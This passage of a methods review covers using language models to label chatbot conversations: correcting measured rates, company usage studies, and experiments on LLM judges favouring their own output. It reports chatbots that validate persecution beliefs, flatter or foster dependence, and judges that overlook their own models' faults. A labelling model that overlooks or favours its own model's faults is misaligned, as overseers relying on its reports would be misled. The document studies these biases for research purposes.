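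Suppose 800 of the 10,000 conversations are ambiguous, and 500 of those are among the 1,200 that the model flagged. The other 700 flags are clear cases, so the rate lies between 7%, if none of the ambiguous conversations count, and 15%, if all 800 do. A clearer codebook rule for the ambiguous conversations would narrow this range, but more human labels would not, because the range comes from the codebook and not from sampling.

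Researchers can find the ambiguous conversations without having people read all 10,000. Several models label the whole corpus, and the texts they disagree on serve as a first guess at which are ambiguous. People then judge ambiguity in a random sample, and the researcher uses their judgments to correct the guess with the same formula that design-based supervised learning uses for labels. Nakamura and colleagues advise counting a text as ambiguous whenever a reasonable alternative reading remains, because counting too few can produce a range that excludes the right answer, whereas counting too many only widens it.

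The basic bounds assume that the labels on clear texts are correct, although an appendix relaxes this. That assumption is doubtful for many of the labellers described above. If the model wrongly flags clear texts, both ends of the range will be too high, so the labels on those texts may need a separate correction.

Bounds can also be too wide to show which of two rates is higher. If the rate is between 7% and 15% by day and between 10% and 18% at night, the night rate could be anywhere from 5 points lower to 11 points higher than the day rate. The extremes are unlikely, since they require every ambiguous conversation to count as a request in one period and none in the other. A researcher who assumes that ambiguous conversations should be read the same way day and night could report a much narrower range, but would have to defend that assumption, because people may write differently at night.

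## AI companies labelling their own chatbots' conversations

All the statistical corrections depend on people reading a random sample of the texts under study. Chatbot companies hold by far the largest collections of conversations, but their privacy rules mostly keep staff from reading them. The companies also tend to use their own models as labellers, so the same company often makes both the labeller and the system being studied.

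*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to study conversations with its chatbot, Claude, and makes the case for using a model instead of human reviewers. Users share sensitive personal and business information with chatbots, reviewers would have to read repetitive and sometimes distressing material, and no team could read the millions of messages sent each day. The tool can process 100,000 conversations for about 49 dollars.

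Scale and cost are good reasons not to have people label every conversation, but people need to label only a few hundred to usefully check a model's labels. Privacy is the stronger objection because it applies even to a single conversation. The companies have therefore tested their labelling models on substitutes such as public conversations, synthetic conversations and user surveys.

### Topics and conduct

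When the label is the topic of a user's message, it matters little whether the same company made the labeller and the chatbot. The labeller reads what a person wrote, and there is no obvious reason why a GPT model would mistake a recipe request for a coding question just because another GPT model will answer it. It will make mistakes, but a model from another company would probably make similar ones.

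Labels for the chatbot's own conduct are more vulnerable to error. If a company trains both its chatbot and its labeller on ratings that reward warm agreement, the labeller may label flattery as ordinary politeness. Suppose 10% of replies are flattering and the labeller catches 30% of those. The company will report 3%, and reviewers who check the flagged replies will find them correctly labelled. They will find the missed ones only if they also read replies that the labeller did not flag.

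The risk also depends on the kind of conduct being labelled. Any labeller can spot a reply that calls the user "honey", but deciding whether a reply encourages dependence requires a view of what a good reply would have been, and a model gets that view partly from its training. A model can also have blind spots when labelling another company's chatbot. In Chu and colleagues' study, Google's Gemini missed about two thirds of the pushback in replies from other companies' chatbots.

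### What people ask ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's best-known usage study, is mostly about users. It uses a random sample of messages sent from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. Models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family labelled each message for: whether it was for work; its topic; whether the user was asking, doing or expressing; the work activity involved; and how satisfied the user seemed. The models also received up to ten earlier messages. (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella later gave their study of donated conversations the same main title.)

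OpenAI has published its labelling prompts. The prompt for deciding whether a conversation is work-related gives one easy example of each label: "rewrite this HR complaint" is work, and "does ice reduce pimples?" is not. It has no rule for someone learning Python in the hope of changing careers, a case raised in a critique on the blog Thoughtful Technologist. The prompt also includes an instruction not to carry out any requests in the conversation, since a model might otherwise rewrite the complaint instead of labelling it.

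No one at OpenAI read the sampled messages, so the team tested the prompts on WildChat, the public collection. According to the same critique, the test used 149 conversations, and the human coders agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.46 on topic and 0.13 on interaction quality, the label for user satisfaction. According to secondary accounts, the model's kappa with the human labels was about 0.83 for the work label and 0.14 for interaction quality.

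The result for the work label is good, though with 149 conversations it is uncertain by roughly 0.1 either way. On interaction quality, the model apparently did about as well as the people, but the people hardly agreed with each other, so the test can't show whether the model's labels are right. Hicke and Tomlinson had a similar problem labelling whether a chatbot had completed the user's task. The human check was therefore weakest on the label where the model's shared origin with ChatGPT could matter most, since interaction quality is the only one of the five labels that bears on how well ChatGPT performed.

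The study's main finding is that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% of the total to 73%. If the labeller's error rates stayed constant, they could only have made the measured rise smaller than the true one, which would then be at least 20 percentage points. But the error rates may have changed. When the blog's author gave the classifier an invented conversation that was all about work but ended with a casual message, it answered "not work". If more of users' messages just said "thanks" as the year went on, the measured share of work would fall even if they used ChatGPT for the same tasks. Settling this would require human labels for early and late ChatGPT messages, rather than for WildChat.

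The test was also too small to check accuracy on rare topics. Chatterji and colleagues put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages. If WildChat had the same mix of topics as ChatGPT, the test's sample of 149 would contain about three such messages. The exact figure is therefore much less certain than the broad conclusion that companionship is a minor use of ChatGPT. That conclusion is fairly safe, because the share would still be below 4% if the labeller had missed half of the cases.

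WildChat also has a different mix. Its users chose to reach a chatbot through a free research service, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that it overstates programming by a factor of four to seven compared with a broader sample. A labeller's average score on WildChat therefore depends heavily on how well it labels requests from technically minded users.

OpenAI has continued the work with Signals, a public data series that applies the same prompts to 100,000 messages a month from July 2024 to December 2025. OpenAI states that its researchers saw no raw text. It also adds random noise to the counts, so that the published figures reveal little about any individual message. With 100,000 messages, the sampling error on a share near 50% is only about 0.3 percentage points either way, and labelling errors could easily be larger. The same uncertainty applies to work by outside researchers. *How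 People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) adopted existing prompts without a new check because the earlier work had already validated them.

### Emotional cues in users' messages and ChatGPT's replies

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) labelled the chatbot's conduct as well as the user's. The team, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, wrote 25 classifiers (EmoClassifiersV1). Each prompts a language model, presumably one of OpenAI's, to answer a question with yes, no or unsure. Five cover broad themes in a whole conversation, such as loneliness or dependence. Of the other 20, 12 concern the user's messages, six concern the assistant's, and two concern an exchange between them. One checks whether the assistant used a pet name, and others cover mirroring the user and asking personal questions.

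The team ran the classifiers about 36 million times on over 3 million conversations, or about 12 runs per conversation instead of 25. To save effort, the program ran a narrow classifier only if a related broad one had returned "yes", and otherwise recorded a "no".

This shortcut undercounts the assistant's conduct because the narrow classifiers check only conversations that the broad ones have flagged as emotional. If the broad classifiers catch 80% of the relevant conversations, and a narrow one catches 80% of the cases in those, together they find 64%. If ChatGPT calls a user "sweetie" while fixing a spreadsheet, the program may well record no pet name.

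Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples and compared the labels with survey answers from around 400 users. People who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations labelled as showing loneliness, affection or a search for support. This is useful evidence because the survey answers came from users, not another model.

However, the survey is better evidence for the ranking of users than for the counts. If the labeller missed half of each user's affectionate messages, the same users would still rank highest. The survey is also weaker evidence about the six classifiers for the assistant's messages, because it asked how people saw ChatGPT, not what ChatGPT had written to them. It also reached only website users, while the study concerned a voice feature that was at first available only on phones.

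A better test of those six came from a controlled trial by the same team, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. Some participants used a voice the researchers had set up to be engaging, and others used one set up to be emotionally distant. The classifiers for the assistant's messages returned "yes" more often for the engaging voice, as they should if they detect warmth. But they returned "yes" even more often for ordinary text chat. ChatGPT may really be warmer in text, or the classifiers may make different errors on typed replies and on transcripts of speech.

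Conversation length is another possible cause. In the trial, the labeller classified each message separately, and the researchers counted a conversation as positive if any message in it was. If the labeller had a false-positive rate of 1% per message and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 10% of ten-message conversations and about 39% of fifty-message ones. Phang and colleagues point out this bias and adjust for it in an appendix. It could affect their finding that heavy users triggered the classifiers more often, since heavy users may also have longer conversations. The labeller classified each of the 3 million ordinary conversations as a whole, which avoids the problem but makes the two sets of rates hard to compare.

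The trial's participants had given informed consent to the analysis of their individual data, and they produced 31,857 conversations. If that consent allowed people to read the conversations despite the privacy rules, researchers could have labelled a few hundred by hand and measured the classifiers' precision and recall directly.

### Clio's synthetic conversations

Anthropic's Clio groups conversations without a codebook. For each conversation, a Claude model writes a short answer to a question, such as what task the user wanted done. A program groups similar answers, and a model then gives each group a title and a summary. The company's analysts see these descriptions but not the conversations.

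Tamkin and colleagues tested the accuracy of Clio's groups on 19,476 synthetic transcripts in several languages. An automated process divided broad categories into narrower ones and produced transcripts for each, so the correct categories were known without human labelling. Clio put 94% of the transcripts in the correct broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

The transcripts were therefore machine-written, quite possibly by another Claude model. A transcript written to fit one category is likely to be clearer than a real conversation, which may move from a cover letter to a complaint about a manager. If related models wrote and sorted the transcripts, they may also define the categories similarly. The result is good evidence that Clio can sort clear topics, but it doesn't show how well a Claude model judges Claude's behaviour.

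Clio discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations, so that a summary can't identify someone. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, no private information remained in the final groups. But this rule would also hide a fault in Claude's behaviour that affected only a few people.

Anthropic did use human labels for a later study of emotional conversations, *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025). According to the appendix, the researchers tested their definitions and prompts on WildChat conversations they had labelled by hand, and revised both until Claude agreed with the human labels more than 80% of the time. This is a more direct check than using synthetic transcripts, but for a rare category, a program that always answers "no" would also pass. If the researchers measured agreement on the same conversations they used for the revisions, the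 figure is too high.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio for a much harder task, finding conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not their own, or with actions that do not reflect their values. They call this disempowerment "potential" because privacy rules limited them to single transcripts, which seldom show what the user did afterwards. Clio rated 1.5 million conversations for each of the three kinds. The most common severe rating was for potential false beliefs, and fewer than one in 1,000 conversations received it.

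These labels mostly concern Claude's own conduct. In some conversations, Claude had answered a user's story of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED". In others, it had written a user's romantic messages in full and said how many hours to wait before sending them. A labeller that shares Claude's habits could label some of this as helpful. If a Claude model also helps to set the line between mild and severe cases, the codebook can be too lenient in the same way, and even a labeller that follows it perfectly will then undercount severe cases.

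Anthropic's labeller can clearly detect bad conduct, since it found many examples that embarrass the company. It is harder to establish how many it missed, and because the category is so rare, the count may also be too high. Suppose the true rate is 0.5 per 1,000, or 750 of the 1.5 million conversations. A labeller that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the rest will report 600 real cases and about 750 false ones, or 0.9 per 1,000. People could discover the false flags by reading a few hundred flagged conversations. To measure recall, they would need about 40,000 random conversations just to find 20 true cases, or a sample weighted towards conversations whose labels were uncertain.

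Sharma and colleagues also found that conversations rated high on factors such as the user's vulnerability tended to rate higher on disempowerment potential, which they take as support for using those factors as warning signs. But Clio derived both ratings from the same transcript, so an emotional tone could raise both and make them correlate even if vulnerable users are at no greater risk.

Users' ratings are more independent evidence. Conversations labelled as having moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. The labels evidently track something users respond to, although a thumbs-up can't show whether the conversation distorted anyone's beliefs.

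Sharma and colleagues also found that disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. They do not claim to know why, but they mention that the kind of user who submits feedback may have changed. The labeller's errors may also have changed. New versions of Claude were released during that period, and a labeller may flag one version more often than another because of its style, even when both give the same advice.

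### Checks by outsiders and by other companies' models

Outsiders can't repeat these studies on the companies' data. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that outsiders can't read the conversations, try a different classifier or test an idea that the company did not report on. OpenAI has published its usage prompts and the EmoClassifiers, though, so outsiders can test these labellers by running them on public conversations and comparing the results with human labels.

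Donated conversations are closer to ordinary use than WildChat, and they can show whether a labeller works equally well for different groups. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's check, label accuracy for work, coursework and personal use ranged from 84% in Nigeria to 94% in India. With only about 50 conversations per country, the gap could be due to chance. A larger check of this kind would be valuable for OpenAI's global figures.

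A company could also have another company's model label the same conversations. It could run a downloadable model on its own servers to avoid sending private data to a competitor. If the second model finds far more flattery than the company's own, as Claude found more pushback than Gemini in Chu and colleagues' study, the company has reason to suspect that its own model is missing some. Agreement between the two models is less informative, as the American legislators' tweets showed.

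The most direct check would be for a company to ask a random sample of users whether staff may read one particular conversation. It could then use human labels for the shared conversations to correct its estimates. People with the most private conversations would probably refuse more often, which would bias the sample. But the company would already have the model's labels for everyone it asked, so it could compare those who agreed with those who refused without reading the refused conversations. If the labels differed, it could give more weight to the kinds of conversation that people were reluctant to share, though this would not correct for differences the model had missed.

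## Experiments on whether models favour their own output

When a company uses its own model to label its chatbot's conduct, the model may be too lenient. Researchers call this self-preference and have mostly studied it in models that rate the quality of answers. In the basic experiment, a model judges its own text alongside text from other models or people, usually without being told who wrote what. The researcher then compares its verdicts with an independent standard, and the model shows self-preference if it judges its own text more favourably than that standard warrants. The term does not imply that the model has any notion of itself.

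### Recognition and preference in news summaries

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarise 2,000 news articles. They then showed each model pairs of summaries, one its own and the other by another model or a person. In separate prompts, they asked the model which summary was better and which one it had written. They ran every prompt with the summaries in both orders, because swapping them reversed GPT-4's answer 25% of the time and Llama 2's 89% of the time.

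All three models tended to favour their own summaries. The experiment had no human ratings to check them against, but their judgements could not all be right. If two models compare their summaries and agree on which are better, the shares of wins they give themselves add up to 100%. For every pair of models, the total was above 100%, so at least one of the two overrated its own summaries.

Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90% of the time, and the models that recognised their own summaries better also favoured them more strongly. The researchers suspect that recognition causes the preference, but acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove it. Training also made the models more confident in their choices, and this alone could have raised both recognition and preference,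 because both were measured by the probability a model gave to its answer.

### Favouritism or better answers

A model should prefer its own answers when they are better, so that preference alone does not show bias. *Beyond the Surface* (Zhi-Yuan Chen, Hao Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B. Qwen's answers had a win rate of 52.3% when Qwen judged them, 50.0% when Llama did, and 54.5% when three models that had written none of the answers did. Measured against those three models, Qwen if anything underrated its own answers, though a comparison with Llama's judgement alone would suggest that it favoured them.

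Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues use the combined verdict of uninvolved models as the "gold" label, and measure self-preference as the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the gold labels give them. To check these labels, they had people compare 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. The overall win rates were close, at 63% from the people and 66% from the gold labels, but the people and the labels agreed on only 74 of the pairs. Those figures imply a kappa of about 0.43, so the gold labels are more reliable for overall win rates than for individual pairs.

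Tasks with checkable answers don't need a panel. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Wei-Lin Chen, Zhepei Wei and colleagues, 2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and programming. On the mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5 72B was right 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But it still chose its own answer 86% of the time when that answer was wrong.

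Both figures can be true because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose it is right on 960 of 1,000 such problems, and votes for itself on 950 of those and on 34 of the 40 it got wrong. Then about 97% of its votes for itself are correct, but it has missed 85% of its own mistakes. This matters a great deal if the evaluation is meant to find mistakes.

### A baseline for judges that can't tell

Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues found much more self-preference in small models. Qwen2.5 0.5B gave itself a win rate 41.7 percentage points above the gold standard, compared with 2.1 points for the 14B version. But a judge that voted at random would pick its own answers 50% of the time, so if they deserved to win only 8% of the time, it would appear to have a bias of 42 points.

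Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a baseline to deal with this problem. A question that a model answered badly is probably one on which it also judges badly. They therefore took cases where the judge's own answer was inferior to a rival's, replaced it with another model's inferior answer to the same question, and compared the votes:

$$\text{excess} = P(\text{vote for own inferior answer}) - P(\text{vote for another model's inferior answer})$$

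| Judge and task | Votes for its own inferior answer | Excess over other models' inferior answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, general instructions | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Gemma 2 9B, general instructions | 43.5% | +22.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, general knowledge | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

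The smallest Qwen model chose between answers almost at random, regardless of who had written the worse one. Across 37,448 comparisons from four earlier experimental designs, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance.

The result for GPT-4 comes from a repeat of Panickssery and colleagues' experiment and is in the opposite direction to the original. It is weak evidence because the repeat used only 104 summaries and took the judgement of GPT-5, a model from the same company, as its standard.

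The remaining 10.4% is an average, and the share was often higher for larger models. For Qwen2.5 72B, 31% to 40% of the original figure remained on the three tasks with checkable answers. Researchers who want accurate labels usually choose large models, so the average probably understates the problem for them.

The baseline also removes mistakes that the judge shares with other models. If a judge and another model make the same factual error, the judge will pick answers containing that error regardless of who wrote them, and the excess will be zero. That is the right result for a test of favouritism, but a company that checks its chatbot with a model that makes the same errors will still miss them.

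### Mixed results from newer models

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) found that all eight recent models they tested favoured their own answers. The models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written each one. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven did. The gap ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated consultations with patients, the gap averaged about 0.6 positions.

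Poor judgement can't explain all of this. Claude Opus 5 wrote the answers that ranked highest overall, and it placed them almost one position higher than the other judges did. A judge that ranked at random would have placed them lower than the others did.

Models may seem to favour their own output partly because they favour a particular style of answer. A model that favours cautious answers will write them, and may also rank other models' cautious answers highly. Ansari and colleagues did not test for this, and their check by physicians was still incomplete. The result also depends on the measure used. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.2 positions higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale, perhaps because it scores everything strictly.

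Other recent studies found little or no effect. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), five leading models predicted how well research ideas would work, and were almost equally optimistic about their own ideas and other models' ideas. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120B scored its own summaries within 1.5 points of the other judges' scores, although the experiment could have detected only a large bias.

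Two studies tested whether judges favour output from their own model family after subtracting both human ratings and the verdicts of unrelated judges. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no such preference in any of three model families, while *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, found one in most pairs of related models. Because the results are mixed, a finding about one judge and task may not apply to another.

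### Telling the judge who wrote the text

A judge that shows no self-preference on unlabelled text may still change its verdict when told who wrote it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested this with material that had no writing style. Ten models each made 30 selections, choosing 20 story elements each time from a fixed list of 200, and then rated all the selections on a seven-point scale. A simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

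When the selections had no authorship labels, most models rated their own higher, largely because some models made better selections and some judges gave higher scores overall. After the researchers adjusted for both, the advantage was 0.18 points, and it disappeared when they excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

The researchers then told the judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half of these statements were false. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher when described as the judge's own, and its true source made little difference. Six of the ten judges both raised their scores for "own" work and lowered them for "other" work. In a second experiment, on research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores.

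When Ansari and colleagues showed the judges the real name of the model behind each answer, however, the average advantage fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. Hiding the names would therefore have done little to reduce the advantage in that study. Perhaps the judges did not recognise a name such as "gpt-5.6-sol" as their own, whereas the phrase "your own selection" is unambiguous.

It is still sensible to keep authorship out of a labelling prompt and to watch for indirect cues. For example, software that presents a chatbot's reply as the labeller's own previous turn might have the same effect as an "own" label, but Chae and colleagues did not test such cues.

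### Attempts to remove the effect

Rewriting the text can disguise its author. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 rewrite two models' answers in the same style, which reduced Llama 3.1 8B's self-preference from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Mahbub and Feng tried paraphrasing and replacing words with synonyms. But when Roytburg and colleagues applied their own baseline to Mahbub and Feng's set-up, two of the three judges showed no excess self-preference to remove. Rewriting is also risky for social labels because it may remove the warmth or flattery the labeller is supposed to detect.

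The evidence on whether reasoning reduces this bias is mixed. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues found that judges voted for their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length first. Roytburg and colleagues, using the baseline, found no consistent benefit from reasoning, and some Qwen models became more biased.

In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) recorded how Llama 3.1 8B's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, differed between its biased and unbiased verdicts. They then used the difference to adjust the activations while the model judged. Three of the four versions they tested reversed 97% of the model's unjustified verdicts for itself. But those versions also reversed 47% to 93% of its justified verdicts for itself, and 20% to 50% of its correct verdicts for the other model. An adjustment that just pushed the model to decide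 against itself would produce a similar pattern.

Further training corrected only 49% of the unjustified votes but reversed far fewer correct ones, about one in ten. Warning the model about self-preference in the prompt corrected none.

### Familiarity, recognition and shared errors

Wataoka and colleagues proposed in 2024 that judges favour familiar text, meaning text they assign a high probability. A model's own output is usually familiar to it, but so is some text from other models. If familiarity fully explained self-preference, a judge would not favour its own output over an equally familiar text from another model.

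Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether models favour their own output by having nine open models judge whether programs passed particular tests. The judges were 1.48 times as likely to overlook a failure in their own programs as in an unrelated model's, even among the quarter of programs most familiar to them.

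The same study also supports recognition as an explanation. The ratio was 1.88 when a judge identified a program as its own and 0.72 when it failed to recognise its own program. This doesn't prove that recognition is the cause, because a judge may claim a program as its own partly because it looks correct. The experiment with false labels is stronger evidence that a belief about authorship can change a verdict, since the material stayed the same.

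A third possible explanation is shared errors, which would not require a judge to treat its own text differently. Pombal and colleagues examined the programming tests that every model had failed, where any "pass" verdict was wrong. Five judges from different families agreed more than chance would predict, with an alpha of 0.15, so they were overlooking some of the same failures. A majority vote among the five reduced GPT-5's self-preference considerably but did not eliminate it.

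### Preference leakage between related models

A judge can also favour another model trained on its text. In *Preference Leakage*, Dawei Li, Renliang Sun and colleagues (2025) trained copies of two small models on 30,000 answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. The three large models then judged the trained copies against each other.

The preference leakage score measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average from both judges. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's rate exceeds it by 10 percentage points, or 20% of the average. With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini. It was about zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so leakage does not affect every pair.

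The score fell as the relationship between the judge and the author of the training text became more distant.

| Who wrote the student's training text | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's text | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge, such as GPT-4o for GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative, such as GPT-4o for GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

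The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers (accuracy was between 30% and 53%), so this kind of preference can't require explicit recognition. The answers did contain traces of their origin, since a small classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time. Rewriting answers to remove their style roughly halved the score for GPT and Gemini, from 17.5% to 9.0%.

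When the students only saw four of the large model's answers as examples in the prompt, the score was slightly negative. Training on a model's text therefore seems to matter much more than seeing a few examples of it. Companies rarely disclose whose text they trained their models on, so a labeller from another company may be less independent than it appears.

### From rating quality to applying a category

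Most of these experiments ask which answer is better, whereas social labelling asks whether a category applies. Pombal and colleagues' main experiment comes closest to labelling. Twelve judges received one criterion at a time, such as "The sentence is all in lowercase", and answered whether a response met it. The measure of self-preference is

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}$$

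A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. For two of the three collections of criteria, a program could check the right answer.

| Judge | Formatting and similar instructions | Programming tests | Medical conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
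| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

Most of the ratios on formatting, including GPT-5's, are too uncertain to distinguish from 1. GPT-5's ratio of 20 on programming is clearly above 1, but GPT-5 gave the right verdict on 97% of all the tests, so the error rate being multiplied by 20 is probably small. GPT-5 also writes better programs than most models, and its failures may be harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared programs of similar difficulty, the ratio fell but mostly stayed between 7 and 15.

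The medical criteria are more like social labels, since some concern how a chatbot communicates. On these criteria, six of the 12 judges were clearly too lenient with their own output and four were clearly too strict. GPT-5's leniency raised its own overall score by about 4.6 points out of 100 relative to the scores it gave other models. However, the reference labels were the majority vote of five models, and leaving a judge's own model family out of the vote raised GPT-5's ratio to about 1.7.

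Self-preference was stronger for criteria that describe a fault, such as being too wordy. It was also stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for criteria easier to verify. Studies of flattery or encouragement of dependence may therefore be prone to self-preference, because the labeller has to find faults that depend on interpretation.

The effect of this bias on a published rate depends on how often the labeller misses cases in general. Suppose that 10% of the replies from each of two chatbots are flattering, and that the labeller is one of the two and misses its own flattering replies 1.5 times as often as the other chatbot's. If it misses 20% of the other chatbot's flattering replies, it will miss 30% of its own, and the measured rates will be 8% and 7%. If it misses 60% and 90%, the measured rates will be 4% and 1%. High miss rates are realistic for social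 categories, as Gemini's labels for pushback showed.

None of these experiments used human reference labels to test whether a labeller makes more mistakes about emotional validation or claims of sentience in its own model's replies than in another's. They also provide little evidence about neutral categories, such as whether a reply asks a follow-up question. Missing a fault favours the chatbot, but neither answer to the follow-up question category is more flattering than the other. A labeller could still misread its own model's habits in neutral categories, but favouritism would not predict the direction of the errors.

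## Other routes to circular results, and a study built to test for them

A labelling model that doesn't favour its own output can still produce a circular result if the codebook, the human labels or the second opinion used to check it depends on the same model or a similar one. The agreement score can then rise without the labels becoming more accurate.

### Codebooks that a model helped to write

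If a model drafts a codebook and then applies it, the researcher will probably see few disagreements, because the definitions follow distinctions the model already makes. Parikh tested how well models can draft a codebook by giving two model runs the 40 chatbot transcripts from which Parikh had derived the categories, without any human notes. The run given no description of the study produced 15 of Parikh's 17 categories for the chatbots' manner. The run given a one-sentence description produced all 17, in a list of 34 that also included several categories that later failed the reliability check.

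Finding categories was therefore fairly easy, but choosing the reliable ones was harder. Three other models ranked the 17 categories by how consistently two readers would apply them, and their ranking had a correlation of only 0.28 with the agreement Parikh observed. With 17 categories and noisy human labels, we can't tell from this correlation whether the models have any skill at this.

Revising a codebook to suit the labeller carries the same risk. Parikh abandoned a further revision because it made the models agree more with each other but no more with any of the human coders. Without the human labels, it would have looked like an improvement. In an earlier run, the codebook included notes about which categories had low agreement, and the models avoided those categories. Parikh then removed the notes.

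### People who see the model's label first

Checking a model's label is easier than labelling a text from scratch, so many projects show people the model's answer and ask them to correct it. But people tend to stay close to the first answer they see, especially if it is plausible, a risk that psychologists call anchoring.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured the effect in an experiment with 410 crowd workers. In the main part, the workers assigned themes to 200 quotes from conversations in New York about Covid vaccines and community support. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some workers saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B, and others saw none.

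| Model being scored | F1 against people who saw no suggestions | F1 against people who saw that model's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The models' labels were the same in both columns, and only the human labels changed. This also changed the study's findings. Without suggestions, human coders applied the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data to four quotes. With GPT-4's suggestions, they applied it to 19, and it rose from the least common personal motive to a tie for second.

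The workers may have accepted some suggestions because the suggestions were right. With 20 themes to consider, people overlook some. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring facts about speakers from what they say, reports that a model found cases its annotators had missed. Schroeder and colleagues had no independent standard for deciding which labels were better. Even if the suggestions improved the labels, the 0.79 can't measure the model's accuracy, because the model helped produce the labels it was scored against.

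Expertise does not seem to prevent anchoring. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators agreed with a model 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a review of labelling in education research, cites evidence that a model's suggestions can make people less accurate when the model is wrong. By contrast, *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) found that student annotators corrected many of a model's mistakes, but that model was older and its mistakes may have been easier to spot.

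*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) reports that hiding the model's labels from two annotators lowered their agreement only slightly and made the work take about 50% longer. The annotators were therefore allowed to correct the model's labels for the remaining texts. The comparison began with only 40 texts, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Schroeder and colleagues found no time saving, although the workers who saw the model's suggestions also had to rate them.

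Recent studies still validate labels in this way. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to label cognitive biases in comments that covert AI agents had written to persuade people. The human reference was the model's label, reversed wherever an annotator marked it as wrong. The agreement between the two annotators (a kappa of 0.84) is also hard to interpret, because both started from the model's labels.

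*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) is more open about the problem. Its human annotator could see the verdicts of the main labeller, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the paper calls the resulting kappa of 0.83 an upper bound. But it also cites GPT-4o's lower kappa of 0.71 with the same annotator as a reason for choosing Sonnet. If the annotator saw only Sonnet's verdicts, anchoring alone could explain that gap.

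Anchored labels also undermine the statistical corrections described above. In the example of 10,000 conversations, the model flagged 12% as requests for comfort. Human reviewers checked 400 conversations and found 20 false flags and 8 missed requests, which gave a corrected rate of 9%. Suppose instead that the reviewers see the model's answers and notice only 5 of the false flags and 2 of the missed requests. The corrected rate is then 11.25%, which is further from the truth, but the estimate looks more precise because its standard error falls from 1.35 to 0.74 points.

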